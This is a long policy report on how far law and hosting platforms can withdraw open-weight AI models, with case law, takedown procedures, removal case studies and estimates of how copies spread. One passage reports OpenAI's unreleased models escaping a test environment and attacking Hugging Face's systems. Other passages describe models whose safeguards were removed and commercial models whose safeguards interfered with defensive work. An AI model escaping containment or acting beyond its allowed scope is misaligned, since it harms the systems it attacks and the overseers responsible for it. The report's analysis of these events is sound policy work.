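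The developer could try to sue the person who passed on the file, but most open-weight licenses allow sharing, so that person may have done nothing wrong. Sharing the file without the license terms would breach the sample hazard clause, but that gives the developer a claim only against the sharer, because the recipient has not agreed to anything.

A recipient who deliberately persuades a licensee to break the contract may be liable for interfering with it. A company that pays a licensee to hand over a gated model might be liable on this basis, but somebody who later finds the file on a public website would not be.

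These gaps matter because so many copies circulate without their original license terms. A startup that builds in good faith on a Gemma derivative mislabeled as MIT-licensed has accepted a license from the uploader, not from Google.

### Trade secrets, digital locks and hacking laws

Trade secret law can protect weights regardless of who wrote them, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. It suits hosted models, and perhaps models shared only with a few partners who promise confidentiality. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this protection. The effect of a leak is less clear. In 2004, a California appeals court considered a claim against someone who had reposted a program that unlocked DVDs, and found that wide publication on the internet had probably destroyed the trade secret. A developer whose weights leaked would therefore have to act within days,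 before they spread widely.

Two parts of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) are relevant, and both depend on copyright. The first lets a copyright owner ask a platform to remove infringing files. The sender must state under penalty of perjury that it acts for the owner, and anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can be liable for damages. The second bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. An ordinary published weights file has no such lock, and if a future model had one, the ban would apply only if the lock guarded copyrighted material.

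The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter computers without permission, such as a thief who breaks into a developer's servers to take the weights. It does not cover someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine after the license ends, because they have not entered anyone else's computer. The Supreme Court also narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a police sergeant who searched a license plate database for money. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, even though he broke his department's rules, because he was entitled to use the database.

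| Legal basis | What the developer needs | Does it bind strangers? | Use against holders of published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | A work with a human author | Yes | Strong if it exists, which is doubtful |
| Contract | Proof that the user agreed | Rarely | Useful against known licensees |
| EU database right | A qualifying database and an EU maker | Yes | Probably none |
| Trade secret | Reasonable secrecy | Those who know of the theft or breach | None after deliberate publication |
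| DMCA | A valid copyright | Yes | Depends on the copyright |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Unauthorized entry to a computer | Yes | None for private use |

A developer that owns the trademark on a model's name can also object when others use the name misleadingly. This adds little protection, because an uploader can avoid the problem by renaming the file.

### What a court could order

A US developer usually has to apply to register its copyright before it can sue. The Copyright Office would therefore consider the question of authorship first, although an applicant it refuses may still go to court. An owner that registered in time and wins can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A model would probably count as one work however many copies the defendant made, so the damages would worry a hobbyist but not a large company.

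Damages for breach of contract are likely to be smaller. They compensate for the developer's own loss, and a developer that gave the model away has lost no sales. Other people, such as the owners of hacked computers, suffer the serious losses from a dangerous model, and the developer cannot collect damages on their behalf. A contract can set the amount of damages in advance, but courts may refuse to enforce an amount far above any plausible loss.

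An injunction, a court order to stop doing something, would be more useful, but US judges do not grant one automatically. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), they have asked whether the claimant faces harm that money cannot repair, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires. A published finding from a government tester would help the developer show that an injunction serves the public interest. Harm that money cannot repair would be harder to show, because the danger is mainly to others and the developer would have to point to harm of its own, such as damage to its reputation.

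Copyright law also allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies, but it is harder to verify that they have been destroyed. When the US Federal Trade Commission settled with the photo app Everalbum in 2021, it required the company to delete face recognition models built with users' photos and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The penalties for a false statement are serious enough that most companies would comply, but this method doesn't work on people who don't care about the penalties.

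In July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing six musical works in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany. Suno must also provide information and pay damages, though the judgment is not final, according to CMS. A songwriter with a clear copyright may therefore have a better chance of getting a model withdrawn than the company that trained it. But Suno can comply because it runs its model as a service, so it can change the model or block German users.

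#### Defendants who are unknown or abroad

A developer can sue an unnamed defendant in the US and ask the court to make a platform or internet provider identify the defendant. Copyright owners can move faster because the DMCA lets them get a subpoena against a hosting platform without first filing a lawsuit. Either way, the platform can hand over only the information it has, which may be a throwaway email address and the IP address of a privacy service.

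A judgment also has to be enforceable where the defendant lives. Courts often refuse to enforce foreign injunctions, so the developer may have to sue again locally. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which makes many civil judgments easier to enforce abroad, excludes intellectual property. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad because more than 170 countries have joined a treaty on enforcing them. But arbitration requires an agreement to arbitrate, so it helps only against people who accepted the contract.

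Courts sometimes apply foreign law. In the Suno case, the Munich judges applied American copyright law to training in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defense. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents this as a landmark victory. A developer could likewise ask a foreign court to consider its rights under several countries' laws, but would still have to show that at least one of those laws protects weights.

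### One revocation, four holders

Suppose an American developer offers a model as a gated download under the sample hazard clause. CAISI publishes a finding that triggers the clause, and the 14 days pass. Four holders still have the weights.

**A cloud company** sells access to the model under a separate signed agreement with the developer. The developer therefore has a straightforward contract claim, and it hardly matters whether copyright protects the weights. The agreement can provide for inspections, fixed damages and a quick hearing. The company would probably stop serving the model before anyone sued, since it has other models to sell and would not want to explain to customers why it kept a dangerous one. Its customers may also have loaded their own copies onto machines they rent from it, and the developer's agreement does not cover those copies unless it explicitly includes them.

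A small startup that clicked to accept the license and then spent six months fine-tuning the model for medical billing would have a weak estoppel defense, because the license warned it about revocation. In Chicago, where courts follow *ProCD*, the developer would have a good chance of enforcing the contract. In New York, the startup could argue that federal copyright law preempts the contract, or at least the duty to delete. Both sides would have reason to settle. The developer might give the startup a few more months to switch models in return for a sworn statement of deletion, but it would probably not get much money. If the startup had instead built on a mislabeled derivative from a stranger's page, the developer would need a copyright claim to compel it to act.

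**An anonymous re-uploader** took the weights from a mirror and now posts them under a new name. If copyright protects the weights, the developer can demand their removal and subpoena the platform for the uploader's details. It might then win a default judgment if the uploader never appears in court. If copyright does not protect the weights, the developer has no good basis for a DMCA notice and no contract with the uploader. It can still show the platform CAISI's finding and ask for removal under the platform's own rules. The platform may well agree, but the uploader can move to another site.

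**A criminal** downloads the renamed file and runs it on a computer abroad to break into company networks. The developer may have a copyright claim, but it does not know the criminal's name, and the criminal would probably ignore an injunction. If the criminal rents a server, the server's owner can shut it down for breach of its own terms. Otherwise the developer can help most by giving evidence to the police, who can investigate the break-ins whether or not anyone owns the weights.

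---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* The research tool blocked Henderson and Lemley's article as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it at another address. The researcher then read a different copy and asked you whether it may be used. I found no answer, so I left the article out, and the section does not lay out its argument as the brief requires. The US case law and statutes, the British and EU rules on protecting weights, and the material on remedies and foreign enforcement come largely from my own knowledge, not the supplied pages, and need checking. If you clear the article, its argument can go in before "Contracts over something nobody owns".

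## What has happened when models were removed from hosting platforms?

A platform can take a model off its own servers without going to court, whoever owns the weights. Hugging Face, GitHub and the image-model site Civitai have all done this, and several developers have deleted their own uploads. Copies or close substitutes survived every removal. Few removals concerned a dangerous capability, and more were over copyright, skipped tests, offensive output or bad publicity.

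### How a model leaves a platform

Hugging Face and GitHub store each project in a repository, a folder with its own web page and a history of changes. Large weights files are usually on Hugging Face, while GitHub mostly holds the code that runs them, so a developer who wants to withdraw a model may have to remove files from both.

The quickest way to remove a model is for the owner to delete its repository or make it private, and the owner needs nobody's permission to do so. Programs that fetch the model from that address then stop working unless they had saved a copy. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), the company tries to delete a user's repositories within 90 days after the user closes their account, but it does not delete copies that other users have made.

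The same terms could also make it harder for a developer to revoke an MIT license. Anyone who makes a repository public grants every user a "perpetual, irrevocable" license to use, copy and distribute its content through the platform. A user could cite that license after the developer had withdrawn the MIT license. The terms also leave any attached open source license in force, so a court would have to decide how the two licenses interact.

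#### Copyright notices

To remove files that somebody else has uploaded, a copyright owner can send a notice under the DMCA. The law shields a platform from liability for its users' infringement if the platform follows a set procedure. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* describes these steps:

1. The owner checks that the copy is unauthorized and sends a sworn notice.
2. If the notice covers a whole repository, GitHub disables it promptly. If it covers only some files, the uploader gets about one business day to change or delete them.
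3. The uploader can send a counter-notice to dispute the claim.
4. The owner then has 10 to 14 days to show GitHub that it has filed a lawsuit. Otherwise GitHub restores the content.

GitHub checks that a takedown notice is complete but leaves the two sides to settle whether the claim is valid. Hugging Face has a similar procedure and gives the rights owner 14 US business days to take legal action after a counter-notice, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

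A fork, which is a copy that another user has made with GitHub's own copying tool, stays online unless the takedown notice names it. If there are more than 100 forks, the copyright owner can ask GitHub to disable all of them, but must swear that they have reviewed a representative number and believe that all or most infringe. GitHub publishes the notices it receives, with personal details removed, and links to the notice where the files used to be.

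The procedure is poorly suited to removing a hazardous model because GitHub accepts these notices only for copyright complaints. Anyone who reposts an MIT-licensed model with its license text has permission to do so, and the developer could not truthfully swear otherwise. Z.ai may not be in that position with GLM-5.3, although most accounts suggest it is. KIberblick, a German AI site, reported the day after the weights appeared that their license was not MIT. If that is right, Z.ai may have other conditions to enforce.

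A weak takedown notice can still succeed. Gorwa and Veale point out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) that uploaders must identify themselves to send a counter-notice, and an anonymous uploader may prefer to lose the files rather than do so.

#### Content rules and gates

A platform can also enforce its own rules, which may be unrelated to copyright. Hugging Face may remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion" if it has a concern. It can delete files, disable public access to them, or suspend the account. It can also "unrank" a model (ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face may unrank Content*), which makes the model harder to find but leaves its files in place.

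Disabling is often temporary. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face employee, no-mad, flagged a Space (an interactive demo that runs on the platform) because its gallery broke the content policy. The owner could still edit the page, and the employee offered to reinstate it once the owner removed the material or added safeguards.

Under the procedure in Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone can report a repository, and the report opens a public discussion. The uploader can then answer the complaint, and other users can see how the company handles it. But if the report describes a dangerous model in detail, readers can learn which model to download before the staff have acted. The employee in the gallery case was responding to a private report, so there is at least one other way to reach the company.

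The mildest measure is gating, which Hugging Face lets uploaders apply to their files. It does not affect anyone who has already downloaded them.

| Measure | Who decides | What goes | What stays online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion by the owner | The uploader | The repository | Other users' copies and derivatives |
| Copyright notice | The claimed owner, unless the uploader disputes it | The repositories named in the notice | Copies the notice did not name |
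| Content policy | The platform | The files, or public access to them | Copies that the platform has not found or acted on |
| Unranking | The platform | The model's place in lists and search results | The files, at the same address |
| Gating | Usually the uploader | Downloads without accepting terms | The files, for anyone who accepts |

### Removals over harmful use

Hugging Face had no content policy when it faced its first well-known case. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher further trained GPT-J, an open language model, on more than 130 million posts from a message board notorious for far-right hate. He let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post on the same board more than 30,000 times and then uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers.

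Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on GPT-4chan's page that he did not support the experiment. He was willing to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser demo. Staff later decided to block access completely. As Gorwa and Veale recount, one user objected that "a model is a tool", which others could use for research into detecting hate speech. The company published its first content policy that August. Copies of the model remained available elsewhere.

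GPT-4chan could flood a forum with abuse, but it gave its users no ability comparable to finding software flaws. Microsoft's VibeVoice comes closer to a hazard because it generates long, natural-sounding speech and can imitate a voice from a short recording, which is useful for both podcasts and fraud. Microsoft released it under the MIT license in August 2025. In early September the company disabled the GitHub repository, saying that people had used the tool in ways that did not match its stated purpose, but it did not describe those uses.

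Microsoft's withdrawal was incomplete even on its own pages. It took down the larger version of the model but left a smaller one on Hugging Face, and it later reopened the GitHub page without the code for generating speech. Within about two weeks of the release, users had already copied both the code and the larger model, and the MIT license allowed them to share their copies.

#### Models of real people

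Civitai hosts thousands of small add-on files that adjust an image generator to produce a particular style, object or person. Early in 2025, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models of identifiable people. Nearly all of the models depicted women, and most were hosted on Civitai.

In May 2025, under pressure from the companies that process its card payments, Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people. It gave uploaders a short period before it removed the files, and users spent that time saving them. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users had begun organizing an archive on Discord even before the announcement, and they re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

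Civitai's notice period was fair to people who had uploaded harmless work, but it gave the archivists time to finish. A developer withdrawing a dangerous model would face the same choice, because customers need a warning and warning them would also prompt others to make copies. The archive was still much smaller than the collection Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The two figures come from different methods, but they suggest that many of the models did not reappear on Hugging Face, at least not immediately.

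#### A version of GLM-5.3 for cyberattacks

The clearest case of a model being removed over a dangerous capability was in early October 2026, when Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, for the newsletter Transformer, that somebody had removed the model's safeguards and put "for offensive cyber" in its name. Z.ai had published the original weights on August 28, so the altered version had been online for six weeks at most.

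Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed this model and not others. In November, the same uploader still had another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards on the site, and anyone who accepted the conditions could download it. The uploader advertised that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

The removal did not reduce what GLM-5.3 can do for an attacker. Taking out a model's safeguards makes it refuse less often, but its capabilities come from the original weights, which Z.ai still offered. Hugging Face removed one convenient package and left the original and several close substitutes in place. To withdraw the capability from its site, Hugging Face would have had to remove every version of GLM-5.3, and there is no sign that Z.ai or anyone else with authority over the model asked for that.

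### Disputes over ownership

In October 2022 the startup Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI, which had supplied computing power for the project and released earlier versions, asked the platform to take it down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face marked the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request. Runway's chief executive replied that Runway had helped to create the model and that the license allowed the release. Stability soon dropped its request, and the model stayed online throughout the dispute.

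Stability also had a safety argument, as one of its executives wrote at the time that the company had held back the new version after regulators and the public raised concerns about misuse. But its request was about ownership, perhaps because there was a set procedure for copyright complaints but not for safety complaints. Hugging Face then had only a general policy for models, with no list of prohibited types.

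Nearly two years later, in August 2024, Runway deleted the model itself, along with everything else it had on Hugging Face. It left a note that it no longer maintained an account there and gave no reason. Programs around the world that were set to download Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Runway's page failed until their owners changed the address. Other users soon put up a mirror, and the thousands of derivative models on Hugging Face and Civitai were unaffected.

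Runway may have removed the model because of a hazard. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse images in a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, and it recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless someone had added safeguards. Runway never linked its decision to that finding. It might equally have wanted to reduce its legal exposure or to stop supporting an old model that was no longer very relevant to its business. Without an explanation, users of the mirror could not tell whether they should stop using the model too.

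Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but within about a week somebody had leaked the weights online for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices to platforms, including Hugging Face and GitHub. A GitHub notice in March targeted a program that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. Removing the program made the weights less convenient to get, but they were still available at their source.

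The LLaMA leak started on BitTorrent, where users download pieces of a file directly from one another, so no central host could receive a notice and delete the file. Converted copies of LLaMA also stayed on Hugging Face for months. Removing them largely stopped mattering in July 2023, when Meta published a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

### A skipped test and a false accusation

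A Microsoft research team released the language model WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024, and deleted it about a day later, saying they had accidentally missed a required test for toxicity, meaning hateful or abusive output. They promised to put the model back after completing the test, but did not do so in the following months.

Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 because its developers had released it without the toxicity test that the company required. Nobody had shown that the model was unusually toxic, but deleting it was sensible because the test might have found a problem. However, the developers had released it under the Apache license, so people who had downloaded it that day could lawfully repost it. They did, and commercial services later offered the copies to their customers. Most people who used WizardLM-2 therefore used it after Microsoft had withdrawn it.

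In October 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google to complain that its Gemma model had invented a rape accusation against her. Within days, Google responded by removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. It explained that Gemma was meant for developers and that other people had been using it to ask factual questions.

Google removed Gemma from the place where the public was most likely to take its answers for facts, but developers could still use the model through Google's API, and anyone could still download the weights. The removal was a reasonable response to the complaint. It would have been nearly useless against a dangerous capability, because an attacker would use the API or the weights instead.

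### The cases compared

| Case | Reason | Who acted | Time online | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, June 2022 | Hate speech | Hugging Face | Days | Copies elsewhere |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, October 2022 | Ownership dispute | Stability AI asked for removal, then gave up | Never removed | Everything |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Copyright, after a leak | Meta, through notices to platforms | Varied by copy | BitTorrent and reposted copies |
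| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Missed toxicity test | Microsoft | About a day | Reposted copies and commercial services |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024 | Not explained | Runway | 22 months | Mirrors and thousands of derivatives |
| Models of real people, May 2025 | Pressure from payment processors over deepfakes | Civitai | Up to about two and a half years | More than 5,000 on Hugging Face |
| VibeVoice, September 2025 | Misuse, not described | Microsoft | About two weeks | A smaller version and users' copies |
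| Gemma in AI Studio, late 2025 | False accusation against a senator | Google | Months | API access and all downloadable weights |
| GLM-5.3 version, October 2026 | Not explained; the uploader advertised it for cyberattacks | Hugging Face | Six weeks at most | The original model and similar versions |

Only the GLM-5.3 version clearly involved a dangerous capability, and VibeVoice is a borderline case. The deepfake models on Civitai seriously harmed the people they depicted, but each file was dangerous mainly to one person. None of these developers withdrew an open-weight model because testing after release had found a dangerous capability. These cases are therefore better evidence of how fast copies spread than of how a developer would act in an emergency.

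Microsoft and Runway deleted models from their own pages, but neither seems to have made a serious effort to remove other people's copies. The licenses for WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice gave Microsoft little ground for a copyright notice, though it could still have asked Hugging Face to remove the copies as a matter of policy.

### How consistently do platforms apply their rules?

Gorwa and Veale write that a platform can judge a model by what its developer intended, how people have misused it, or what it could probably do. Intent is the easiest to check because the model's title and description often state it. Finding misuse requires the platform to watch what happens elsewhere on the internet, and judging capability requires testing or expert knowledge.

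Hugging Face's rules focus mostly on intent. They ban content designed to disrupt computer systems or gain unauthorized access to them, and the removed GLM-5.3 version had that purpose in its name. An uploader can get around a rule based on intent by renaming the same file and describing it as a research tool. Such a rule also misses the most capable models if their developers describe them modestly.

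But Hugging Face has not applied even this test consistently. In November, Stokel-Walker found several other models on the site that their uploaders advertised for offensive security work. The makers of another GLM-5.3 derivative said they had built it for that purpose and tested it by having it produce ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. If the model removed in October broke the rules because of its stated purpose, this one seems to have broken them too.

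The larger group is harder to judge. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Such a label does not show that the uploader intended an attack, and many of these models are probably too weak to help with one. Hugging Face has a rule about purpose but has not adopted one about safeguards, so treating all of these models as violations would stretch the existing rule. Stokel-Walker adds that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes the question more pressing.

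#### Political figures

In a 2023 dispute, Hugging Face used a license to justify a removal that looked political. It took down a model that apparently generated singing in the voice of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and its staff cited the license of the underlying voice software, which prohibited political activities. A second model, named after Winnie the Pooh, a character often used to mock Xi, also disappeared. Hugging Face published a partly redacted request for the first removal and none for the second, so outsiders could not tell whether a government, a rightsholder or somebody else had complained.

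Hugging Face removed singing AI models of Xi Jinping but left similar models of Joe Biden online, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. A ban on political activities should cover both presidents. The most likely explanation is that someone complained about the Xi models and not the Biden ones, since most platforms find violations through complaints. Relying on complaints also lets the people who complain most, or have the most power, decide which rules a platform enforces. GitHub had received a Chinese request about similar voice software in 2021, and Gorwa and Veale found many of the listed repositories still accessible from Europe two years later.

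GitHub has also treated deepfake programs unevenly. In 2019 it quickly removed copies of DeepNude, a program that produced fake nude pictures of women, after the original creator had withdrawn it. It left up a popular face-swapping program that people also used for sexual deepfakes, and for a time its only restriction was requiring users to log in before downloading it. Victims would probably see less of a difference between the two programs, but the distinction is defensible on the basis of intent, since DeepNude had a single, abusive purpose and the face-swapper had several uses.

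#### Deepfake tools in 2026

Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts. When a journalist at Transformer sent the company the addresses of models designed to make such images of celebrities, it removed some but not all of them, even though it did not need to search for them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

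In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study by the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task on June 25, 2026, and used a language model to read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these checked the output, and none checked the user's request. The researchers also gave nine leading image-editing models a picture of a nonexistent woman and one simple request to undress her, and seven produced the image.

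They also put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but never produced a picture. Over a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Most of the sexual requests asked to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. The Spaces' names did not advertise sexual content, so users were not drawn there by a label that a moderator could search for.

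These results have limits. A language model can misread code, and the researchers checked its other classifications by hand only on a sample. They looked at popular public Spaces, which may differ from the rest of the site. They also could not always tell whether the people in the pictures were real. But these limits do not much affect the two simplest findings, that the safeguards were missing and that most of the models complied.

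The study also covers Spaces, over which Hugging Face has much more power than over downloads. Spaces run on servers, and the free ones run on Hugging Face's own servers. The company can switch a Space off like any hosted model. Most people who used these Spaces presumably chose them because they required no installation or technical skill.

Two days after the study appeared, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Delangue to ask what the company had done about it. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites reports that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards and said it could not technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. She asked how many tools the company had identified and removed, and what had prevented it from filtering.

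On August 5, AI Forensics answered part of the technical argument in an update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). It had built a prototype that tests whether a Space will produce such images and had run it on Hugging Face. Both sides could be right. Screening every request to 1.5 million Spaces, each with its own code, would be difficult, but a platform can evidently test the few hundred most popular image editors from outside without doing that.

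Cyber capability is harder to test this way. A reviewer can recognize a fake nude at a glance, but judging whether a model can break into a well-protected network takes specialists and expensive simulations. Hugging Face hosts over 2.9 million models and could not evaluate them all, but it could use published assessments such as CAISI's to choose a few base models and review their derivatives more closely.

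### The case for leaving models up

Hugging Face has long preferred milder measures to deletion. In a post on its approach to openness, it says that it considers potential harm case by case and may make a high-risk model less visible. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists other measures, such as labels for violent or sexual content, documentation of a model's risks, and licenses that restrict its use. These measures suit a site whose users include researchers studying the behavior that a moderator might want to remove.

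Hugging Face's argument became stronger in July 2026, when autonomous AI agents attacked the company, carrying out tens of thousands of actions against its systems. OpenAI later said the attackers were its own unreleased models, which had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the solution to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Stack's *OpenAI has tough questions to answer on Hugging Face attack*.

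Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models. Boudier (2026) explains in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that this failed because investigators must submit large amounts of real attack data, and the models' safeguards interfered. The team used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, Fortune reported in *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, concluded that unrestricted open-weight models are vital for defense.

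The episode is good evidence that defenders need capable models that will not refuse to examine an attack. It is weaker evidence for hosting versions advertised for breaking into other people's systems, because the team used GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model from a known developer. Hugging Face could remove every model marketed for attacks and still host GLM-5.2.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a widely used tool for removing safeguards from models, told Stokel-Walker that the result is just "an answering machine". He says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese news summary of the reporting. He is well placed to know his users, but he also has an interest in saying this, and downloads from a public site don't show why people want a model.

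Security researchers have faced this problem before with ordinary software. In 2021, while hackers were attacking flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email system, GitHub removed code that showed how to exploit them. Because Microsoft owns GitHub, critics suspected a conflict of interest. Researchers also objected that publishing such code after a fix is available is a normal way to test defenses. GitHub consulted its users and adopted a narrower rule, aimed mainly at attackers who use GitHub itself to deliver malware.

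That rule does not easily apply to AI models. Exploit code becomes less useful as people install the fix, but GLM-5.3 can write new exploits for other flaws. But Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Anthropic's program shows that defenders approved by the developer can benefit from a model without a public download. Hugging Face's experience shows what can happen to a defender who has no suitable access when an attack begins. A platform could reduce that problem by hosting sensitive models behind a gate that verifies applicants' identities and work. The gate on the surviving GLM-5.3 version does not do this, since the person who runs it advertises the model's lack of restrictions.

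Critics doubt that the benefits of unrestricted models justify the present arrangement. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that these models help professionals investigate flaws. But he sees a difference between a determined criminal privately removing a model's safeguards and a popular site offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the potential benefits do not outweigh the risks.

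Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for ways to let users adapt a model to their work without removing nearly all its restrictions. A security firm might then have a model that analyzes malicious code but still refuses to help with fraud or weapons. With open weights, though, anyone could try to remove the remaining restrictions as well.

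## Does removing a model reduce misuse if copies survive?

Removing a model can reduce misuse even if copies survive, because many people use only what they can find easily and run cheaply. The effect is probably greatest for a very large model with no comparable alternative, and it shrinks once somebody publishes a smaller version or a similarly capable model. Removal does almost nothing to stop a capable group that already has the file.

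### How far files spread

Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, so researchers can trace part of a model's spread. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* used these declarations to draw family trees of models. One of IBM's Granite language models had 146 derivatives over five generations, and some lineages reached nearly 40 generations. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveled off. A developer who withdrew a model during the fast stage would see new derivatives appear while still contacting the owners of earlier ones.

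An adapter, a small file that adjusts a base model, cannot run without that model's weights, but a compressed or fully fine-tuned version contains everything it needs. The family trees also include only declared relationships, so they omit models that people repost under a new name without mentioning the parent.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's own records to study 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, a repository named "stable-diffusion-v1-5" received 2.4% of downloads and an "archive" of it received 1.1%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, so these are almost certainly re-uploads that appeared after Runway deleted the original in August 2024. Together they received 3.5% of downloads, more than the most popular single entry, DeepSeek-R1, at 2.8%.

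Runway's deletion therefore did little to reduce downloads of the model, although a developer that also asked platforms to remove the copies might have reduced them more.

### What a download count measures

A download count is a poor estimate of how many people have a model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files in a repository, usually a small configuration file. This includes requests that only check a file's details without downloading it. For GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, the site counts requests for every file.

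Counting each file as a download can inflate the figures for large models. In late July 2026, Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF* page, which hosts compressed versions of Z.ai's model, showed 480,497 downloads for the previous month. One 4-bit version is split into 11 files. If everyone had chosen that version and downloaded all of it, the count would represent fewer than 44,000 complete copies.

Counts can also be too low. A company may download a model once and copy it to hundreds of machines, and Hugging Face can't see copies that people share through BitTorrent or on hard drives. Saved local copies, private networks and the later removal of spam also affect the numbers, as yjernite explains in *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*

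Longpre and colleagues reduced these errors by counting at most one download per user per day and leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Even then, older models had suspiciously high totals because automated software kept loading them without using them. For some rankings, the researchers therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

People can also inflate a count deliberately. In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. The page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency from Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names in one of two machine-generated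 patterns. HiddenLayer, a security firm, concluded that the download figure was almost certainly inflated too.

The figure of 244,000 therefore does not show how fast people copy a real model. The case is better evidence about platforms, because a malicious upload became the most prominent item on Hugging Face before the company removed it.

### Why a few surviving copies are enough

Suppose a model has 10,000 genuine downloads a day and its developer removes it on day 30. By then people have made 300,000 copies. If 99.9% of the holders delete theirs, 300 copies remain, and anyone who has one could restart distribution.

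Correcting the download count makes little difference to this result. If only one in ten downloads produced a separate copy, 30 would survive. Even if each of the 300,000 holders had a one-in-300,000 chance of keeping the file, the chance that at least one of them kept it would be about 63% (1 − e⁻¹). A developer that needs to be able to remove every copy should not publish the weights.

But the developer can still affect how many more people get the model. At the old rate, another 300,000 downloads would follow in the next 30 days. If the surviving copies supplied a hypothetical 500 people a day, only 15,000 people would get the model in that time, so removal would have prevented 95% of the new downloads.

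Misuse would probably fall by less than 95%, because people who plan to do harm may search harder for a copy than people who are merely curious. Early removal also helps. If the developer acted on day 3, the same deletion rate would leave 30 copies, which is plenty to restart distribution, but up to 270,000 fewer people would have downloaded the model from its official page in the first month.

### The argument from friction

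Law scholars and policy writers who disagree about removal mostly disagree about how much this inconvenience, or friction, matters. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that attackers would have to get a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on a large cloud company's servers, and that a US ban could apply to both. He thinks a ban would drive dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies.

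*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) responds to such proposals by arguing that people can copy weights at almost no cost and that copies are already all over the world. Stout would leave the files alone and have the companies that provide access to models watch for abuse. Both writers therefore look to service providers for control, but they disagree on whether providers should refuse to serve a dangerous model to anyone or only to abusive users.

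Attackers can avoid major platforms and cloud companies, though MacCarthy says they would have to use one. Meta's first LLaMA model spread through BitTorrent, and a small model can run on a home computer. Stout's claim that copying costs almost nothing is also less accurate for the largest models. GLM-5.2 is 1.51 terabytes and would take about a day and a half to download at 100 megabits per second.

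The download records support MacCarthy's broader point that most users depend on a few suppliers. Longpre and colleagues found that over 22% of recent downloads came from three groups that convert other developers' models into formats that are easier to run. If these groups and Hugging Face dropped a model, a newcomer would have to find a copy elsewhere and perhaps convert it. In 2023, Gorwa and Veale described Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy.

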